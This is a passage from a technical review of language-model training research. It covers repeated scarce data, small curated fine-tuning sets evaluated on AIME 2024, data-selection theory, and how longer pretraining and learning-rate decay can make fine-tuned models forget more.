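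Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the usual advice to stop at about four passes when all the text comes from one source. They attribute the difference to the English text, which acts as regularisation by continuing to give the model something new to learn. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because four passes is roughly how far one can repeat text and still do almost as well as with new text, whereas 15 to 20 repeats gave the lowest loss when no more German was available. Training on a single source can also reach its lowest loss after many passes. Kim and colleagues got the best results from a 300-million-parameter model with 16 passes over 200 million tokens, using strong weight decay. Plentiful English text probably does help, but by less than the comparison with four passes suggests.

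If text is scarce only because of a strict filter, loosening the filter can work better than repeating the text more times. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web dataset by quality score, about 26 million tokens, with larger selections that included lower-scoring documents. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%.

Adding a different kind of text that is plentiful can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into English training data and estimated that this could double the effective number of tokens, even for tests that involved only ordinary language.

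Li and colleagues found that fewer repeats were best. They repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text up to seven times within a much larger amount of web text. The best number was around five for mathematics and lower for the others. Their scarce text made up at least 2.5% of all tokens before any repetition, compared with about 0.1% for the larger of the two German models. It is unclear whether this explains the difference in the best number of repeats, because changing that share between 2.5% and 10% hardly affected their results.

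The kind of text clearly matters, but there is no simple rule yet. Li and colleagues found that subjects with a lower test loss benefited from more repeats. Chai and Xiong, who trained on one source at a time, found that text with a more predictable mix of tokens tolerated fewer passes. After 16 passes, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. The two studies measured predictability differently, and Li and colleagues tested only four subjects.

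### Getting more out of the same text

A developer with plenty of compute can use it for better training methods instead of more passes over the same data. Kim and colleagues found that very strong weight decay let larger models keep improving on only 200 million tokens. They estimate that the loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit.

Averaging several models did better still. Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on the same text, with different random starting values and data orders, then averaged the scores that the models gave to each possible next token. Three models already had a loss below 3.43. They estimated that unlimited models would reach 3.34, or 3.27 with training settings chosen to suit the group. Those settings used more passes and less weight decay than the best settings for a single model. Each model therefore overfitted more, but the models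 made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

Kim and colleagues estimate that combining all these methods would match the standard approach trained on 5.17 times as much data. The figure depends on extrapolating both the size and the number of models to infinity, so no run achieved it. Because a large group of models also takes a lot of computation to use, they trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

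The methods also worked at a more practical scale. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical web pages. A group of models that made several passes over 4 billion tokens beat a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion.

Another approach is to hide part of the text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage in two forms, one intact and one with random tokens replaced by a blank marker. The training loss was

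(loss on the intact text) + λ·(loss on the masked text),

where λ sets how much the second part counts. With some of the earlier words missing, a model can't rely as much on memorising exact passages and has to learn patterns that hold more generally.

On 100 million unique tokens, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The loss of the smallest model, with 72 million parameters, fell by only about 0.006. Xu and colleagues estimate that at 200 to 400 million tokens, masking is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. The baseline for this estimate already had strong weight decay, so it isn't comparable with the figure of 5.17, whose baseline was the standard approach. Masking also takes more compute per step, because the model processes each passage twice.

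Varying how a program divides text into tokens has a similar purpose. A word that is one token in the first pass might be two in the next. Chai and Xiong found that this raised the loss by 0.01 bits per byte with four passes but lowered it by 0.15 with 16. It therefore makes sense only when repetition causes substantial overfitting.

### Do diffusion models use scarce data better?

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. Each repetition hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model new problems to solve. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion models benefit more from repeated text than autoregressive models do.

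Xu and colleagues reproduced that advantage and showed that it came largely from weak regularisation. They trained both kinds of model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay improved both the autoregressive and diffusion models, and the large gap between them disappeared. The results were similar for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters. The remaining difference of 0.06 doesn't show that the autoregressive model is better, because the figure for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues did not tune the other diffusion settings to the same extent. Masking also helps autoregressive models, which suggests that diffusion models do get some regularisation from hiding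 tokens, but a developer can get much of the same benefit without switching to a diffusion model.

### What new data is still worth

New text is still valuable with all of these methods. When Xu and colleagues tuned the training for each combination of model size and dataset, larger models gained more from extra unique data than smaller ones. The usual three-term formula does not account for this difference.

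The pattern can be different in fine-tuning, where datasets are often small and dozens of passes are common. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned models that find documents relevant to a search query. They trained each one until its loss on held-out data began to rise and recorded the lowest loss it reached. This was approximately proportional to

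1/(N^0.16·U^0.21),

where N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and U is the number of unique training examples.

In Fu and Zhan's formula, doubling the unique examples lowered the best possible loss by about 14%, and doubling the parameters lowered it by about 10%. For one medium-sized model, going from 5,000 examples to 320,000 lowered the loss from 1.11 to 0.46. Changing the learning rate affected how long it took to reach the lowest loss but barely changed that loss. In the formula, the absolute benefit of extra data shrinks as the model grows, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found in pretraining. Fu and Zhan started from models already trained on a large body of text, so their results may not apply to a model trained only on the scarce data.

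## Can a small selected set beat a large one?

Fu and Zhan's search models kept improving as the fine-tuning set grew, but in 2025 two research groups reported that language models fine-tuned on about 1,000 carefully chosen problems could match or beat models fine-tuned on more than 50 times as many. Both groups used selection, which means training only on a small subset of task examples, usually chosen for their difficulty or correctness. Unlike filtering web text, which removes bad documents, selection also discards good examples.

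A selected set often beats a random set of the same size. It beats the whole pool it came from much less often, and several comparisons that seem to show a selected set beating its pool also changed the source of the data.

### Why hard examples can be worth more

Suppose a classifier has to learn a cut-off on a single measurement, with class A above it and class B below. Of 1,000 correctly labelled examples, the two nearest to the cut-off, one on each side, locate it as precisely as the full set does. An example's distance from the boundary between classes is called its margin, and examples with smaller margins are harder.

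In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to a linear classifier with many inputs. They ranked a pool of examples by margin, or distance from the classification boundary, and trained on a fraction of them. With plenty of data, the hardest examples gave a lower error than a random set of the same size, but the easiest examples were better when data was scarce. A classifier with few examples can learn only the rough direction of the boundary, and examples far from it show that direction more clearly.

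In this theory, the error from randomly chosen examples is eventually proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Always keeping the same fraction, such as the hardest 10%, lowers the error quickly at first, but the error then returns to the same power law. If the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many examples under a 1/n law, but under an exponential law it takes only as many additional examples as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

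Selection reduces the amount of training, but someone still has to collect the growing pool. The exponential law also requires an almost perfect ranking. If the boundary used for ranking is 10° away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

Experiments partly confirmed the theory. On CIFAR-10, the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the pool grew, and on three image collections the error fell faster than a power law over the range tested. But most of the ten difficulty scores that Sorscher and colleagues compared did poorly on ImageNet. With the best score, they could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative images, which may have left less to discard.

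Selecting data by any of the scores also made the classes more unequal in size, so the researchers had to rebalance them. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such methods generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, the range in which they would have to succeed to beat the power law.

Pretraining let researchers select a much smaller share of the data. A network pretrained on a large version of ImageNet did as well after fine-tuning on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as it did after fine-tuning on all of it. Earlier researchers, who trained from scratch, had needed about half of CIFAR-10 to match the results from the full set.

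### Wrong labels and imperfect selectors

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the theory to data with wrong labels. It uses three linear rules: the truth, a labeller that provides the training labels, and a selector that decides which examples to keep. A rule's error rate is its angle from the truth divided by 180°, so a labeller that is 18° off gets 10% of the labels wrong.

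Let x be an example's inputs, w the selector's weights (scaled to length one) and c a cut-off. Selection by difficulty keeps an example if

|x·w| ≤ c (hard examples) or |x·w| ≥ c (easy examples).

Selection by correctness also requires the example's label to match the one the selector would give. In both cases, the final classifier trains only on the remaining examples.

Wrong labels cluster near the boundary between classes. If the labeller's boundary is rotated 18° from the true one, almost half of the examples very close to the true boundary have the wrong label, compared with about 0.1% of those one standard deviation away. A small set of hard examples, which lie near the boundary, can therefore contain a far higher share of errors than the pool it came from.

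Dohmatob and colleagues simulated four cases, comparing the hardest examples with random sets of the same size and with the whole pool.

| Pool | Accurate labeller | Inaccurate labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Large | Keep a small set of the hardest examples | Keep everything |

These simulations did not test keeping the easiest examples. The researchers proved separately that when data is abundant, the labeller is inaccurate and the selector is almost perfect, keeping the easiest examples works best for any given set size.

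They then tested the theory on ImageNet, using one trained network both to label the images and to choose which to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when that network had trained on only 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, the result was close to that of training on the true labels. Selecting hard, valid examples also prevented model collapse over several rounds of relabelling.

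### How small can the set be?

In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) derived the best selection of training examples for a linear classifier trained on squared error. If data is abundant and the labeller and selector are both perfect, the best set has only about 2N examples, where N is the number of inputs. The table applies the theory to 1,000 inputs and a pool of 100,000 examples.

| Training set | Error rate |
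|---|---|
| 2,000 random examples | 20.6% |
| All 100,000 examples | 2.4% |
| The 2,000 hardest examples | 0.27% |
| 2,000 examples in thin bands just off the boundary | 0.23% |

The small set clearly beats the large one here, but partly because training uses squared error. If the label is 1 and the classifier outputs 3 for an easy example, the classification is correct, but training still counts the difference of 2 as an error and adjusts the weights. Examples that are all at nearly the same small distance from the boundary avoid this problem.

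With squared error and no selection, the error rate falls only as 1/√n. Dohmatob notes that this slow rate is typical of losses without an exponential tail, meaning losses that do not shrink rapidly as confidence in the correct answer grows. Sorscher and colleagues used a different training rule and got a rate of 1/n without selection. The usual loss for classifiers and language models has an exponential tail, so selection may have less advantage over the full dataset with that loss.

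When examples are scarce, selecting a subset helps only slightly, even in theory. With far fewer examples than inputs and a perfect selector, it is best to keep the easiest 54% of the examples. For 100 inputs per example, this lowers the error rate from about 47.5% to 47.1%. With a poor selector, it is best to keep all the examples.

Training a good selector also takes labels. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, studied a case where someone can label only part of a pool and must use some of those labels to train the selector. A selector trained on too few labels chooses badly, but training it on too many leaves few for the examples it chooses. The best split is in between, and Cui and Lu found the same pattern when diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

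Which examples were best also depended on where the selector came from. In the small-data case, easy examples worked better than hard ones when a perfect selector was provided. When the selector had to learn from the same limited labels, easy examples were consistently worse because they reinforced the selector's mistakes.

The final classifier's error could also peak when the selector was near its interpolation threshold, where the selector overfitted and chose a misleading set. This happened even though the final training set was always the same size.

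A small set can beat a large one even when the selector is imperfect. In two further examples, Cui and Lu trained the selector on a fully labelled dataset and used it to choose part of that dataset. Training on the chosen part could give a lower error than training on all of it.

### A thousand maths problems

The best-known results for language models concern AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from a US competition for secondary-school students. Dohmatob and colleagues collected scores from several papers. They listed 56.7% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected examples, 53.3% for one fine-tuned on the full pool of 59,000 that those examples came from, and 50.2% for one fine-tuned on a different set of 114,000. On hard questions alone, they listed 28.4% for 1,000 examples and 64.9% for a million. They concluded that smaller training sets are better for average performance and larger ones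 are better for hard questions, but the original papers do not support such a clear division.

The first two scores come from *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025). They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two smaller language models could solve, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. They used the resulting 1,000 examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters.

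The 56.7% came from an extra step during the test. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. When they tested both models in the same way, without this step, the one trained on the selected set answered 15 of 30 questions correctly (50.0%) and the one trained on the full pool answered 16 (53.3%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points in favour of the selected set to 20 points in favour of the pool. On two larger tests, the models scored within half a point of each other.

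The experiment therefore shows that a small set can do about as well as a large one with much less compute, since fine-tuning took 7 GPU hours instead of 394, but it doesn't show that the small set was better. The choice of examples also mattered when the size of the set was fixed. Training on 1,000 random examples from the pool gave 36.7%, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%.

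Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, chose 817 problems from tens of millions. They kept problems that strong reasoning models often failed to solve, then collected solutions from people and models, discarded wrong ones and picked those with clear steps and frequent checking. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% before fine-tuning and 57.1% after fine-tuning on this set. It scored 50.2% when they fine-tuned it on the 114,000 examples instead, and 6.5% when they used 100,000 maths solutions of a more conventional kind.

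The last result is a clear case of a large dataset doing harm. But Ye and colleagues did not choose their 817 problems from either of the large datasets, and the 114,000 examples also included science, coding and puzzles. The comparisons therefore changed the content and style of the data as well as the amount.

### The same test for every model

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several public models under one procedure, giving each model eight attempts at each question. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The "published" scores come from earlier papers, which used different procedures.

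| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Published score | Score in Sun and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0%, or 56.7% with extra reasoning | 35.8% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| R1-Distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | 64.2% |
| OpenThinker2 | About 1 million | | 71.7% |

In this test, the three models trained on the most examples scored highest. The 114,000-example model beat LIMO by about 10 points, whereas Ye and colleagues had found LIMO ahead by 7. They had trained their own model on those examples, so differences in training could explain part of the reversal. Sun and colleagues suggest that some published scores are too high because they come from a single attempt at each question.

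Small differences in AIME 2024 scores mean little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives margins of error of about 3 to 8 points for a group of smaller models.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on sets of different sizes from one collection, so that only the amount of data varied. The sets contained long, correct solutions that DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote for problems from several branches of mathematics. They divided the exam into four levels of difficulty, based on how well existing models did.

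| Examples | Easy (4 questions) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% | 63.8% |

About 1,000 examples were enough for nearly all of the gain on questions of medium difficulty. Beyond that, more data mainly helped on hard questions. The small drop from 10,000 to 20,000 examples could easily be due to chance. Every run made five passes over its data, so models trained on larger sets also trained for more steps.

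Dohmatob and colleagues quote a score for a model trained on a million examples. That score is for the 12 hard questions, for which Sun and colleagues' own table gives 64.6%. The model is OpenThinker2, so the comparison changes the dataset as well as its size. On the four hardest questions, adding data did not help, and every fine-tuned model in the size comparison scored at or near 0%.

Extra data raised the score on both the whole exam and its hard questions, so no theory is needed to reconcile the two results. Dohmatob and colleagues' explanation also fits the experiments poorly. Stronger models such as Gemini and R1 wrote most of the solutions, but the explanation treats the model being fine-tuned as the labeller. It also assumes that this model is accurate on most of the exam but not on the hard questions, whereas Qwen answered only about 15% to 27% of the whole exam correctly before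 fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain on hard questions to greater reliability. A long solution fails if any step fails. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem only 35% of the time. At 97% per step, it solves the problem 74% of the time. Consistent with this, LIMO solved about 88% of the exam questions at least once in eight attempts, close to R1's 90%, but its average score was 25 points lower.

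### What the small sets depend on

Pretraining supplies most of what these models know about mathematics. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, which had trained on better data, particularly in mathematics and code. Ye and colleagues and the s1 team both conclude that fine-tuning on a small set mainly draws out abilities the model already has.

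Results from another model family fit this view. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on the LIMO data, compared with 4.2% after fine-tuning on a dataset that the paper classes as low quality. On an easier maths test, it scored higher with the LIMO data, at 58.8% against 44.2%. Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than the Qwen models, so its pretraining data may not be the only reason for its low scores.

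The teacher model that writes the solutions also matters. The s1.1 model was trained on the same 1,000 questions as s1, but with solutions from R1 instead of Gemini, and it scored 20.5 points higher in Sun and colleagues' test. Counting only the 1,000 examples leaves out the teacher's own training and the models used to search the pool for suitable questions.

Ye and colleagues tested how much the selection itself adds by comparing three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by R1. Using past AIME problems instead of easier ones raised the score on AIME 2024 by 16 points, to 51.5%. Past AIME problems resemble that test most closely, but they also gave the best result on a broader maths test. In another experiment, they kept 500 problems fixed and varied the quality of the solutions. The best solutions gave a score about 15 points higher than the worst.

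Sun and colleagues found that selecting examples helped much less once all the data consisted of long, correct solutions by R1. A model trained on their general set of 1,000 examples scored 55.7%, about the same as s1.1 and LIMO in the same test. Choosing examples that resembled the medium and hard exam questions gave 56.0%, while choosing dissimilar ones gave 49.6%. On the hard questions, even choosing examples that resembled those exact questions helped less than doubling the size of a general set.

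These findings are compatible because selection can help a lot when the pool contains many easy problems or poor solutions, but little when nearly everything in it is already suitable. Keeping only long solutions also selects mildly for difficulty, so the general set was not a purely random sample of mathematics.

Selecting only correct solutions seems less essential here than in the theory. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason through a problem, and a solution with a wrong answer can still demonstrate this. They did not test whether removing the wrong solutions would have helped.

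### Facts the model did not know

The case for small fine-tuning sets began with work on conversation. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues found that about 1,000 examples could be enough to teach a pretrained model to respond in the way users prefer. They suggested that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it style and format. That would explain why a small set can be enough for conversation, and perhaps for reasoning, but it gives no reason to expect one to teach new facts.

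In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short factual questions and varied the share of answers that it had not already learned in pretraining. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. It also became more likely to give false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned.

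Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts by then. With longer training, leaving those facts out gave better results, so a smaller set could beat a larger one even though every example in the larger set was true. Examples that the model could answer only some of the time were particularly useful because they helped it answer similar questions in the test, so training only on the facts it knew best did not give the best results.

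## Can longer pretraining make the finished model worse?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where longer pretraining improved a model before fine-tuning but made the fine-tuned model worse. They call this catastrophic overtraining. It is surprising because pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, which is why small fine-tuning sets can be enough. Later experiments suggest that much of the harm comes from lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and that the amount of text matters less.

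### A better base model, a worse fine-tuned one

OLMo-1B is an open language model with about 1 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned several of them on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with responses, and chose the best of seven learning rates for each one.

Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on every task evaluated. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares responses to instructions with those of a reference model, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

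When Springer and colleagues instead fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving scores on image tasks. But the fine-tuned models got worse at some text tasks, including a test of everyday physical reasoning.

A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have trained for long enough. The harm to OLMo-1B appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The larger model had trained on only about 430 per parameter. If the harm depends on this ratio, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Developers do train at ratios close to that. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

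Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found weaker signs of harm at lower ratios. They pretrained separate 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion to 320 billion tokens, trained each one further on mathematical text, and then fine-tuned it on maths problems. Accuracy on new maths problems rose from about 8% with 20 billion tokens to 14% with 80 billion, but only to 16% with 320 billion. Accuracy on other kinds of reasoning fell from 25.6% with 160 billion tokens to 24.8% with 320 billion. It fell from 31.6% to 29.9% when the models also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Drops this small could be due to chance.

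### Why the loss can exceed the gain

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so the model usually loses some of its general ability, which researchers call forgetting. Springer and colleagues argue that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to these changes, so that a change of the same size causes more forgetting. At first, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Eventually the extra forgetting outweighs the improvement, and further pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

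Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the increase in loss on the pretraining text as

½·κ·r²,

where r is the distance that the parameters move and κ is the sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move in that direction. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine.

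| Pretraining tokens (relative) | Loss before the change | Sharpness (κ) | Loss after a change of 0.1 | Loss after a change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2 | 3.01 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 4 | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 2.84 | 6 | 2.87 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 2.80 | 10 | 2.85 | 3.00 |

With the smaller change, more pretraining still helps at every step. With the larger one, the last doubling does more harm than good.

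Springer and colleagues observed this pattern in small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, that they trained from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. In the simplest test, they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of a 30-million-parameter model. The longer the model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. As pretraining grew longer, the noisy model's perplexity first fell and then rose, and the rise began earlier with more noise.

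They also proved that this happens in a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But the noise then disturbs that pattern too, which raises the expected error by 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the pattern therefore reduces the total expected error only if σ is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.2, learning a pattern of strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds 0.2, but learning a pattern of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 and adds 0.02. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so overfitting isn't the cause.

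Fine-tuning had a similar effect to noise. At a given fine-tuning learning rate, the parameters moved about equally far however long the model had been pretrained, but models pretrained for longer were damaged more. Springer and colleagues then chose the best learning rate for each task and model. The longest pretraining still led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning in four of the six tasks they highlight, and to worse results on the fine-tuning task itself in two.

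Sharpness may not fully explain the damage. Springer and colleagues found that large changes raised the loss by much more than the quadratic formula predicts, while Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually predicted too much damage from fine-tuning. The two teams used different models and fine-tuning data, which may account for the disagreement.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable in language models, including OLMo, but made it more stable in small image networks.

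### Is the cause the data or the learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) offer a rival explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Developers normally lower the learning rate during pretraining because this improves the base model, the model before fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering it also makes the model sharper, and that the added sharpness causes the extra forgetting.

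A simple case shows why the learning rate might limit sharpness. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½·κ·x², where κ is the sharpness and the minimum is at x = 0. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηκ. If κ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so training cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with sharpness above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows sharpness up to 200. This limit is only a rough guide for language models, which train on random batches with a more complicated algorithm.

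Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion). Both models' developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness, estimated from how much noise changed the models' predictions, stayed steady during the constant phase and jumped when the rate fell. When the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining. They consider the evidence convincing but acknowledge that it does not prove causation.

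The OLMo-1B result is harder to interpret because its checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had a lower learning rate as well as more data. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their small controlled runs they lowered the rate to zero for every model. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens, so a difference in the final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. However, the rate fell gradually over most of each run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

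Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, separated the effects of training length and learning rate more cleanly, but they studied quantization instead of fine-tuning. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory and, like fine-tuning, changes every parameter slightly. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, copied it at six points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens, and finished training each copy with a falling rate. All six copies lost about the same amount of accuracy when quantized. When the rate instead fell gradually over the whole run, models trained for longer lost more accuracy. With a 70-million-parameter model, the loss grew somewhat with more data under both schedules, but it grew more slowly when the rate stayed constant until the end.

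| Experiment | Tokens per parameter (approximate) | Learning rate | Damage as tokens increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B | Up to 3,000 | Lower at later checkpoints | Rises |
| Springer and colleagues, 30 million parameters | 130 to 4,300 | Falls gradually to zero in every run | Rises |
| Rofin and colleagues, SmolLM3 | Up to 3,300 | Constant | Little change |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, 160 million parameters | 75 to 625 | Constant, then lowered | Little change |
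| Watts and colleagues, 60 million parameters | 200 to 3,200 | Constant, then lowered over the last 10% | Rises |

The third row suggests that a large amount of data does little harm while the learning rate stays constant. The last row, which also concerns quantization, suggests that more data can make a model more fragile even when the rate falls only at the end. But the rate falls over the last 10% of the run, so a longer run also has a longer decline. In a separate test with the data fixed at 192 billion tokens, Watts and colleagues found that shorter declines led to less forgetting. The last row therefore does not separate the effect of the total amount of data from the effect of the amount processed while the rate was falling. Lowering the learning rate probably accounts for much of the harm, but the experiments do not rule out a separate effect of data volume at thousands of tokens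 per parameter.

### Reducing the damage

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune with a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each at a range of learning rates, and compared the results at equal loss on the fine-tuning data. The models trained at lower rates had forgotten less. Doubling the step size moved a model's internal representations about twice as far but lowered the fine-tuning loss by less than twice as much, so models trained with larger steps had changed more by the time they reached the same loss.

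Rofin and colleagues measured only the loss on the fine-tuning examples themselves, not on new examples of the same task. Springer and colleagues found that a learning rate low enough to prevent the damage can also leave the model worse at the task. Whether longer pretraining does harm therefore depends partly on how much the model must change to learn the task.

Another option is not to lower the learning rate during pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared a constant rate with several falling schedules on the same amount of data. For each measure, the table shows the results for the constant rate and the best falling schedule.

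| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 0.7 points higher |

In the 1-billion-parameter models, lowering the learning rate during pretraining led to two to three times the sharpness of a constant rate. The gains from a constant rate after fine-tuning are small, and a developer who plans to use the model without fine-tuning would be better off lowering the rate. The comparison also holds the data fixed, so it does not show whether a constant rate would let a model keep benefiting from more pretraining.

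Watts and colleagues tested this more directly with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters θ that have a low loss even after the most harmful small change:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε), for changes ε no longer than ρ.

At each step, the algorithm moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and calculates what adjustment would reduce the loss from there. It then applies that adjustment to the original parameters. This takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary step.

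Researchers pretrained models with 60 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on computer code. After the longest pretraining, fine-tuning raised the loss on the original kind of text by about 0.5 with ordinary training but only 0.1 with the sharpness-aware method. This advantage grew with the amount of pretraining data. Whether more pretraining data helped or hurt depended on the training method. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, ordinary models eventually became more fragile as pretraining improved them, while the sharpness-aware models kept improving over the range tested.

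The sharpness-aware method takes less compute when used only at the end of pretraining. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, with and without the method. The sharpness-aware model was slightly worse before fine-tuning, scoring 42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks. But it lost 31% less performance than the other model after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, 22% less on another, and 35% less on general instructions. It also lost 40% less from 4-bit quantization. For fine-tuning on a fourth dataset, of music, the paper reports a benefit in one place and none in another.

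Developers can also make the change from pretraining to fine-tuning less abrupt. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, start fine-tuning with the loss

(1 − α)·(pretraining loss) + α·(fine-tuning loss),

and raise α steadily from 0 to 1. When they repeated the OLMo-1B experiment this way, the damage from long pretraining was smaller. The harm therefore depends on how fine-tuning begins as well as on the pretrained model.

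A related idea is to mix in some of the original data throughout, but the results are less clear. When Qi and colleagues trained a model further on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, it later scored 19.3% on a maths test. The score was 16.2% when they replaced 1.6 billion of those tokens with general web text, 21.0% when they replaced 8 billion, and 15.2% when they replaced 16 billion. This irregular pattern makes it hard to recommend a particular share.

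### Starting from an already trained network

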